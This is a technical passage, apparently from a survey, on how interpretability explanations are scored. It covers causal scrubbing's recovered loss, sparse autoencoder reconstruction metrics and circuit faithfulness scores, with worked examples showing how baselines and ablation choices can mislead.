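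The model is extremely confident, so its mistakes on shuffled labels produce a very high loss, which makes for a weak baseline. With shuffled labels, the model is still right 61% of the time by chance. An average loss of 4.30 therefore implies a loss of about 11 on each mistake, which means the model typically gave the shuffled label a probability of around 1 in 60,000.

After publication, the researchers agreed that they should probably have included the comparison. They defended the result by arguing that scrubbing preserves the variance and confidence of the model's outputs. When a scrubbed model is wrong, it is therefore usually confidently wrong and incurs a high loss, which a constant guess avoids. They expected that recalibrating the scrubbed model's outputs would alone make it much better than a constant.

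Some evidence supports this reply. With the first two claims in place, one version of the explanation had a loss of 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess, but its answers were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So the scrubbed outputs carried information that barely showed in the loss. Shuffled labels are also a reasonable zero point for causal scrubbing, because swaps recombine the model's own confident outputs and would not normally turn them into a constant guess. But 72% does not mean that the explanation accounts for 72% of what the model does. A reader also needs the losses, and preferably the accuracy and the loss of a constant guess.

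### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs with known mechanisms. One program added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order, and the score worked as intended. The correct explanation had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits left the error at 0, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same subtotal. Otherwise, the error grew as the claimed order differed more from the real one.

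The final sum does not depend on the order, so causal scrubbing detected a difference in the steps. It can likewise show that a mergesort explanation of a quicksort program is wrong, if the explanation has separate nodes for the intermediate lists. The test cannot determine which algorithm the program uses if a single node stands for "sorts the list".

Another program exposed a more serious weakness. It received three digits and a last number that was either +1 or −1, and it was supposed to add them all up. In fact it always returned the sum plus 2, so its mean absolute error was 2. The false explanation was that the last number did not matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced the last number at random:

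| Effect of the swap on the last number | Share of cases | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 | 16 |
| Average after scrubbing | | 2 | 6 |
| Average before scrubbing | | 2 | 4 |

Some errors shrank and others grew by the same amount, so the mean absolute error stayed at 2. With shuffled labels the error was 6, so the false explanation scored 1 − (2 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%.

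Squared error rises from 4 to 6, which reveals the damage, but the percentage of loss recovered might hide it. If each of the three digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the mean squared error with shuffled labels is about 55.5. The false explanation then scores 1 − (6 − 4)/(55.5 − 4), or about 96%, which many reviewers would accept.

Comparing the outputs on each input gives a clearer answer, because half of the outputs change by 2. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking individual inputs for this reason, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so.

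In a smaller example, the percentage is undefined. A program should return the XOR of two bits, but it actually returns the first bit. The false explanation is that it returns the second. The program, its scrubbed version and the baseline with shuffled labels are each wrong half the time. Scheurer and colleagues describe the recovered loss as 100%, but the formula gives 1 − 0/0, because the program does no better than its baseline and so has no performance for an explanation to recover.

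Cancellation requires a model that makes errors. If the loss is already at its minimum on every input, a swap cannot lower it on some inputs to offset increases on others. The bracket model's loss was only 0.0003, so cancellation could offset very little damage. It could offset much more in a language model predicting ordinary text, where the loss is much higher.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* nevertheless defends average loss, arguing that comparing every output would require an explanation to reproduce random noise in the model, which may have nothing to do with why the model performs well. A critic replied in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that what looks like noise on one dataset may come from a mechanism that matters on another. The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Average loss may be enough to test an explanation of why a model does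 well on a dataset, but not a claim about how the model produces its outputs, because a swap that changes those outputs has changed something the claim was meant to cover.

An explanation can match every output of a model and still leave out part of its mechanism. One of the researchers gave the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with a single sin(x) component reproduces the output exactly but omits two components that cancel each other out.

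### Correlations that the explanation leaves out

A test can only distinguish two features if the dataset contains inputs on which they differ. Redwood Research initially described the bracket model's counting heads as checking only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the condition that the string starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93%, which suggests that the heads check both. But the researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The wrong description agreed with the right one on all but a few of the random strings with equal counts.

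If the two features had agreed on every string, causal scrubbing would have given both descriptions the same score. To tell the descriptions apart, researchers can find or construct inputs on which the features differ, such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing bracket.

Leaving out a component can also make an explanation look better than it is. In the Mary and John circuit, some heads oppose the name-movers by lowering the probability of "Mary". Suppose the name-movers contribute 5 to the logit difference, the opposing heads −2 and some other helpful heads 1.5, for a total of 4.5. If an explanation mentions only the name-movers, the algorithm can take everything else from other sentences. On those sentences the remaining heads promote or suppress other names, so they may contribute roughly nothing to the choice between Mary and John.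 The scrubbed difference is then about 5, which is higher than the original, and the test doesn't show that the explanation has omitted heads that help.

Noise can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model's output contains random noise with a variance of 4. An author may divide the noise into two equal halves, each with a variance of 1, and treat both as unimportant. In the real model the halves always move together, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the algorithm draws them from different inputs, the sum has a variance of only 2, and the scrubbed model performs better than it should.

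Something similar happened with the bracket model. The researchers made their account of the depth-checking head more specific by splitting the activation it receives into several terms and sampling each from a different input. The score should have fallen, but it rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the improvement was illegitimate. Some activations carried evidence of imbalance that the explanation had not predicted, and mixing terms from different inputs diluted this evidence.

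The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* also constructs a case in which the choice of swaps reveals the right answer. A model either guesses one bit of a scrambled code that it can't compute or answers "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

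Now suppose someone falsely claims that the model's output represents the correct bit in hard rounds and the model's guess in easy rounds. When the correct bit in a hard round is 1, the algorithm may use the output from any easy round in which the model guessed 1. About half of the hard rounds get such an output and earn 10 points. Easy rounds do worse than before, but the average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, roughly ten times the model's actual score.

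### An adversary who picks the swaps

Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to an explanation. Each detail rules out some swaps, because inputs must then agree on more things before the algorithm can swap their activations. If an added detail changes the score considerably, the original explanation left out something important. In the bracket example, the adversary could require all the terms to be sampled from the same input, which would lower the score from 84% back to 77%.

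Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later described the same idea as testing an explanation with the worst set of swaps it permits, instead of the fullest set. A participant in the discussion pointed out that choosing individual swaps is more powerful than adding details. An adversary who adds details can only divide the inputs into smaller groups. In the sum with an offset, random sampling within any group turns +1 into −1 as often as it turns −1 into +1, so the mean absolute error remains 2. But an adversary who always replaces the last number with +1 raises the error to 3 and exposes the false explanation.

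The proposal was unfinished. The adversary may want to describe the network with a graph incompatible with the original, and the researchers did not know how to combine the two. They also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. If they are right, a practical test of this kind cannot be a sound oracle for explanations in general.

Causal scrubbing can also give an approximately true explanation a poor score by repeating a small error many times. The depth-checking head classifies a string as unbalanced if there is evidence of imbalance at any position, and the algorithm samples every position separately, so small errors accumulate. With 40 samples and a 2% chance of unpredicted evidence in each, 55% of balanced strings would contain some. In one of the experiments, the scrubbed model's loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

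For claims about continuous quantities, the test can be too weak instead. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value in the explanation. If a component represents a quantity that never takes the same value twice in the dataset, each activation can only replace itself, so the claim passes without being tested.

Shlegeris suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as computing one prediction of an explanation, namely that all the permitted swaps will preserve the average output. This seems a better description than calling it a test of whether the explanation is true, because, as Shlegeris put it, "False hypotheses can make true predictions". A failed prediction means that something in the explanation is wrong or missing, but a successful one means only that the explanation has passed one demanding experiment on one dataset.

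This view is less helpful with a score of 72%, because a strict reading would count anything below 100% as a failed prediction. A few months after *Causal Scrubbing* was published, Shlegeris admitted to being confused about what such numbers meant. Shlegeris would have taken a score of about 95% as support for an explanation being basically correct, but did not know whether much lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but argued for judging techniques by their usefulness in practical tasks. Few researchers had adopted the method, and the review suggested this was because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. But another researcher replied that the published account of a network trained on modular addition had held up quite well under a hand-made version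 of the test.

### Recovered loss for sparse autoencoders

Researchers use the same kind of score for sparse autoencoders, which supply the vocabulary for many explanations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. In the basic version, an activation x goes through two steps:

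- h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
- x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The list h records how strongly each feature is present, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second step uses h to build x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation x. Training rewards reconstructions that are close to x and lists in which most values are zero.

To calculate recovered loss, researchers run the language model three times: normally, with x̂ in place of x, and with zeros in place of x. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, use a score equivalent to

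recovered loss = (zero-ablation loss − reconstruction loss) / (zero-ablation loss − model loss)

This is the causal scrubbing formula with zero ablation as the baseline instead of shuffled labels. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also use zero ablation as the baseline.

The baseline is often easy to beat. Many autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the running total that carries results from each layer of a transformer to the next. Setting it to zero halfway through the model erases everything the earlier layers computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that the resulting loss is so high that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score.

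Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 running on the reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The two figures are compatible because large increases in training compute produce small reductions in loss. If a model's loss is 2 and zero ablation raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% still leaves an extra loss of 0.18. This extra loss is tiny compared with the gap of 10 but can be large compared with the difference between two generations of models. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to report the equivalent amount of training compute.

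Another option is to report the extra loss directly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for nine models, under the name "splice cost". For GPT-2 the splice cost was 0.081, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by about 8%. For Pythia-6.9B it was 0.238, a fall of about 21%. If zero ablation had raised Pythia-6.9B's loss to 10, the conventional score would still have been 96.6%.

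The same figures allow a comparison like the one for GPT-4. Pythia-6.9B's loss rose from 2.967 to 3.205 after the substitution. The intact Pythia-1.4B, with about a fifth as many parameters, had a loss of 3.190 on the same number of predictions. So replacing one set of activations with its reconstruction eliminated the larger model's advantage over the smaller one. An explanation built from those features might still describe simple behaviour well, but the autoencoder could have failed to reconstruct whatever made the larger model better.

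A good reconstruction does not show that the features are meaningful either. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) interprets a higher recovered loss as evidence that an autoencoder has captured the features most important to the model's predictions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt this by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which training could adjust the dictionary's directions only slightly from their random starting values. These versions closely matched ordinary autoencoders in the loss after substitution, and sometimes did better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to ask exactly which claim about a feature each evaluation supports. A score that nearly random directions can match is evidence that the features together preserve information, but not that training discovered the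 model's own concepts.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature and use just one feature at a time. It would reconstruct everything perfectly and recover 100% of the loss, but the dictionary would be only a list of activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee that the same features will appear again.

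Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging autoencoders. They compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that one design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction but substantially better at separating independent concepts. Someone who chose by recovered loss alone would have rejected the design that was more useful for building explanations. Even calling it "necessary" to recover a particular percentage of the loss seems too strong, because the percentage depends so heavily on the baseline.

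Some researchers set the pass mark as a loss instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all their weights set to zero and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on a choice between two continuations. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. This pass mark is easier to interpret than a percentage because it does not depend on how badly a damaged model performs. It still depends on how the rest of the network is ablated, which in this case was mean ablation with averages taken over the training data.

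## Circuit faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

The most direct test of a circuit is to ablate the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour survives. Researchers summarise the result in a faithfulness score, which has the same form as recovered loss and depends on a baseline in the same way. The score also depends on which values replace the ablated activations. This second dependence has proved the harder problem, because changing those values can reverse the ranking of two circuits.

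### The score and its baseline

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, usually the logit difference, and m(C) is the performance of the circuit on its own. The empty circuit, ∅, is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit and 1 if it does as well as the whole model.

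Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. The score still depends on the empty circuit:

| Logit difference of the empty circuit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 0.5 |
| −4 | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) | 0.875 |

The baseline would be 0 if the fully ablated model favoured neither name, and 2 if the replacements still carried some information about the answer. It could be −4 if the replacements came from a sentence with the two names swapped, because the fully ablated model would then give the answer to that sentence.

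Miller and colleagues give a real example, in which a model has to say whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With every component mean-ablated, the model was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. It was never right when every component was resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler score for the Mary and John circuit, m(C)/m(N), which amounts to a baseline of 0. They reported 87%, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.1 against the model's 3.56. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name in this version, and that it does worse than the empty circuit in the version with a measured baseline. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, reports negative scores as they are instead of raising them to zero, because the sign carries information.

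### The removal test

A high faithfulness score suggests that a circuit is enough for the behaviour, but the rest of the network might be enough too. To check this, researchers ablate the circuit itself and keep everything else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the result on the same scale:

removal score = (m(N without C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

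A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a removal score of 0.

The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a model has two components, P and Q, which both output 4 on some input and 0 when ablated. In one version the model's logit difference is the larger of the two outputs, and in another it is the smaller:

| Logit difference | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness score | Removal score |
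|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of P and Q | P | 1 | 1 |
| Larger of P and Q | P and Q | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of P and Q | P | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller of P and Q | P and Q | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, P can produce the behaviour alone and Q is a backup, so only the removal test shows that the circuit is missing something. In the third row, removing P destroys the behaviour, but P cannot produce it alone, so the omission shows up only in the faithfulness score.

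The third row also illustrates that the removal test is easier to pass, because damaging a mechanism takes much less knowledge than isolating one. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares several search methods and finds that nearly all of them got similarly low removal scores, even though their circuits differed clearly in faithfulness.

Comparing a circuit ablation with random ablations helps show whether the damage is specific to the circuit. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) makes this comparison in a model that rates data samples for usefulness. Ablating the identified circuits reduced the correlation between the model's new and old ratings to below 0.1, while random ablations left it above 0.89. The damage therefore came from losing those particular connections rather than from ablation in general.

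Wang and colleagues originally set a stricter requirement. The circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after researchers delete any subset of the circuit's components from both. A circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test on many prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that avoid testing every subset. Niels and Iván, in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, also found that the original definitions have odd consequences. For example, removing components from some incomplete circuits makes them complete.

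### One circuit, many scores

In 2024 Miller and colleagues tested the Mary and John circuit again, changing one detail of the method at a time:

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole attention heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
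| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences with the names in the order BABA instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which most closely matches the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. They suggest that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit with a score like that, and might have settled on a different circuit. There was no standard method, since the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different combinations of choices.

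The last row of the table concerns how the scores are averaged. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. Some prompts in the real data had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

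*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extremes to the formula. When the model itself barely favours one answer, the denominator is close to zero and a small discrepancy produces an extreme score. The paper recommends dividing the sums, as Wang and colleagues did. This addresses the outliers, but a circuit could still match the model only on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full output probabilities, which involves no such ratio, and looked for the inputs with the largest discrepancies. The Mary and John circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both diverged from their models on ordinary inputs from the original tasks.

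Differences between kinds of replacement are harder to dismiss, because they can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of the transformer's connections carries only the position numbers. Resampling leaves these numbers unchanged because they are the same in every input, so the circuit need not include the connection. Zero ablation erases them, which makes the connection necessary.

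Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and concluded that three automated search methods, which used resampling, failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues changed the searches to work with connections and used the resampling circuit as the ground truth. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". Zero ablation of the Mary and John circuit tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it predict a name next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part intact and tests only the choice between names. In a discussion of the work, Miller and colleagues agreed that an average over ordinary web text would work as well as zero ablation for the broader task. Treating the ablation as part of the task seems the right way to understand the disagreement, but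 it means that a score is close to meaningless unless the report states what replaced the ablated activations and what data the replacement came from.

### What MIB standardised

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare search methods fairly. Its circuit track covers the Mary and John task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four language models. The replacement activations for each prompt come from a fixed counterfactual, a similar prompt that usually has a different answer. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the final scores come from a private test set. For the Mary and John task, this set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

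The benchmark also avoids choosing a single circuit size. Each method must produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a score of 1, where 0 is best.

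The two areas correspond to different goals that researchers had given the same name. If a circuit scores 1.2 because it omits heads that oppose the right answer, the extra 0.2 improves the CPR and worsens the CMD. Someone looking for the parts that help would want the CPR, and someone trying to explain the whole computation would want the CMD.

A method can get a good CMD without finding a small circuit. Suppose a method recovers nothing with up to 2% of the connections but everything from 5% onwards. Its CMD is about 0.035, close to the best results for GPT-2 small. For comparison, a method that recovers nothing with up to 50% of the connections and then improves linearly to a perfect score at 100% has a CMD of 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25), about what random circuits score in the benchmark. But the 2% at which the first method still recovers nothing is about 640 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections,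 and most people who want an explanation would prefer a smaller circuit than that.

Two curves can also cross, which their areas don't show. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, again on the Mary and John task. The ordinary model has the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60. The two models need circuits of the same size to score 85%, but above that the ordinary model needs the larger circuit, so which model has the simpler mechanism depends on the pass mark.

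MIB improved comparability between scores by using a single kind of ablation, but it did not establish that this kind is the correct one. The results also favour methods that use the same kind. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, one search method had a CMD of 0.28 with mean ablation and 0.03 with the counterfactual prompts. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because the search with counterfactual prompts more closely resembles the test.

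### When the worse circuit scores higher

A pass mark matters less if researchers only want to choose between two circuits, but even then the score can mislead them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of exactly equal size, so that neither could win by keeping more of the model. They used four language-model tasks with published circuits, and ten small models from the InterpBench benchmark whose mechanisms are known. Every circuit received two numbers:

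- F, the faithfulness score, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the model's on 100 prompts. It is the negative of the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so a perfect circuit scores 0.
- Q, the yardstick, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model on 100 other prompts. Geng and colleagues always measured it under resampling, whichever ablation they used for F. (On one task, Greater-Than, Q is the share of valid answers instead.)

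They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F.

In the first experiment, they made the circuits by editing the published ones. They removed between one component and 75% of the components, and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. When they compared the edited circuits with each other, the share of misranked pairs varied greatly with the ablation used for F:

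| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than (choose a later year) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their zero-ablation scores would have been slightly less accurate than tossing a coin. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points below the other's. On the Mary and John task, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation did.

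The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and EAP-IG refines the estimate over several steps. ACDC removes connections and checks the effect on the output, while Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, with resampling for both F and Q, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

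These percentages make the errors look more serious than they are, because many of the misranked pairs were nearly tied. Across the 959 misranked pairs, the median difference in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, or 300 runs, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two runs. Another 100 prompts might well reverse the order of many of these pairs. The errors were larger under zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points.

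F and Q can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is about 0.002 for the first circuit and 0.47 for the second, so the first has a much better F, but only the second gives the right answer. Here the first circuit seems the better account of a model that was almost evenly split, and Q seems to be the misleading measure. Geng and colleagues recognise that the two measures can disagree, and argue that what matters is whether the disagreements lead people to choose substantially worse circuits.

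Changing the formula did not remove the problem. They also calculated F from logit differences and from probability differences, and all three versions favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among the search results for the four tasks. The three versions use the same ablated runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

### Context distortion

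Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs come from ablated components. A component may then behave as it never would in the intact model, and this affects some circuits more than others.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's logit difference is R + S. Component S outputs 2. Component R outputs x + c − 3, or zero if that is negative, where x is 4 on this input and c is a constant 3 from another component. R therefore outputs 4 and the total is 6. On the reference sentences x is 0 and both R and S output 0. Circuit A keeps R and circuit B keeps S, and neither includes the component that supplies c:

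| Ablation | Score of circuit A | Score of circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (c stays at 3) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Zero (c becomes 0) | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Circuit A contains the component that contributes most in the intact model, but that component relies on a constant that zero ablation removes. Arguably the constant belongs in the circuit, in which case zero ablation has correctly shown that A is incomplete. Even then, the test result is no reason to prefer circuit B.

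To see whether something similar had happened in their experiments, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the search results that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 combinations per pair and counted a success only if the same combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

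This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original ablation was resampling. In 60 cases, restoring very few connections was enough, typically 17 into a single component. So resampling can distort the context too, even though its activations come from real prompts.

The experiment is good evidence that the surrounding activations affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they explain most misrankings. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and with 50 attempts per pair, it would be useful to know how often the same procedure could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. The restored activations may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic tool rather than a new score.

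A more basic objection is that the yardstick is also measured under ablation. The rise in misranking on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4% is a rise in disagreement between a score and a yardstick that uses resampling. Someone who thought zero ablation was the proper test could use it for the yardstick and blame resampling for the disagreement.

Geng and colleagues offer some evidence for their choice of resampling. The known mechanisms in the ten small models had a Q between 97% and 100%, and Q generally fell as the team replaced more of a published circuit. Resampling is therefore a sensible way to test circuits, but it is not neutral. For example, the published circuit for Python documentation had a Q of only 34%. Either the circuit is poor or resampling gives it unsuitable inputs, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. There may be no neutral method, because running a circuit always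 requires putting something in place of the rest of the model.

### Searching for a high score

Errors in a faithfulness score matter more when a search optimises the score, because keeping the best-scoring of many circuits selects for anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the test. Testing on new prompts guards against a circuit that works only on the prompts used in the search. But if the final test uses the same kind of ablation as the search, new prompts don't guard against a circuit that scores well only under that ablation.

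Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, optimised a faithfulness score directly. A reinforcement-learning agent started with the 3,000 connections in GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranked highest for a behaviour, and removed some at each step. Its reward was the change in

w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, K is 3,000, f is the faithfulness score and τ is a target for that score. The weights w and λ make falling below the target much more costly than keeping extra connections. Once the circuit is above the target, the agent can gain only by making it smaller.

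Khadka acknowledged that such a circuit might be an artefact of the reward, and checked for this in three ways:

- **Known components:** does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers identified?
- **Necessity:** does the behaviour disappear when the circuit is ablated? This is the removal test.
- **Specificity:** does a random circuit of the same size fail?

The agent trained on twelve behaviours and then produced circuits for seven new ones. The circuits did well on all three checks. Six of the new behaviours had known components, and the circuits contained all or nearly all of them, such as 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. The faithfulness score after removing the circuit was between −0.05 and 0.04, and the random circuits scored 0.00.

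The first check is the most valuable because it does not use the reward's own measure, but a large circuit can pass it easily. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had 628 connections, and therefore 1,256 ends. GPT-2 small has 158 components in this analysis, counting its input and output, so there are about eight ends per component. It would not be surprising if such a circuit included the seven known components. A fairer test would count how many of the seven a random circuit of 628 connections includes.

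None of the checks penalises unnecessary connections. For the same behaviour, Khadka found that ACDC could reach a score of 0.94 with only 67 connections. The agent's circuit passed every check with more than nine times as many. It scored 0.997, so some of the extra connections may have contributed a little. A circuit made up of the whole model would contain every known component, be perfectly faithful and leave nothing behind when removed. Khadka says that the agent's circuits are not minimal, and presents the work as evidence that a search procedure can transfer to new behaviours.

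The results show that the agent did more than copy the ranking it started from. In nine of ten comparisons, its circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-ranked connections. Deleting the lower-ranked connections it had kept also usually reduced the score. This supports the claim that the agent was good at finding faithful circuits, but success was still measured by the score it had trained on.

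### What random circuits can rule out

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether any set of that many connections would have done as well. It also shows the score to expect by chance, which is not always zero. In *Query Circuits*, random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a circuit that scores 0.2 on those tasks might be no better than a random one.

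For a small circuit, however, random circuits of the same size are a very weak baseline. Suppose a behaviour needs three particular connections to carry information from input to output. A random sample of 1% of a large model's connections will include all three about once in a million tries. Almost any method that finds part of the route will beat these random circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones. Each circuit beat all of its random counterparts, although the 75 differed in structure. The comparison is good evidence that the search methods found something relevant, but it does not help choose among the 75, and it cannot detect missing or surplus connections.

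Comparing a proposed circuit with a similar one, such as a circuit for a related task, is a stricter test than comparing it with a random one. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, found that a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task. This result, which a random control would not have revealed, casts doubt on any claim that the pronoun circuit is the mechanism specific to pronouns.

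Another option is to alter the circuit slightly, as Geng and colleagues did. In their version, the published Mary and John circuit has 963 connections and a Q of 99.00%. Circuits with one connection swapped for an arbitrary one averaged 98.96%, and those with 48 swapped, or 5%, averaged 94.68%. If the pass mark were 90%, a typical circuit with 48 swaps would pass. The average fell to 66% with a fifth of the connections swapped and to 53% with half. The test can therefore detect a badly wrong circuit but is not precise enough to support a claim about each connection.

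Faithfulness scores also do not test a mechanistic explanation's description of what each component does, because researchers can calculate a score without it. They need a list of the circuit's components and connections, but if somebody relabelled the name-mover heads as "heads that detect repetition", the score would not change.

A correct circuit can also fail. In one of the small models with a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with 180 edited versions. Under zero ablation, 129 of the edited circuits scored higher than the true one despite having a lower Q, and on average they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often. Under resampling this happened only twice, with an average difference of 0.07 points. A faithfulness score is therefore neither a sound oracle nor a complete one. A low score under zero ablation alone is a poor reason to reject a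 circuit, but the case against it is much stronger if it also scores badly when the replacements come from similar prompts.

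## Metamorphic relations: testing how things should change

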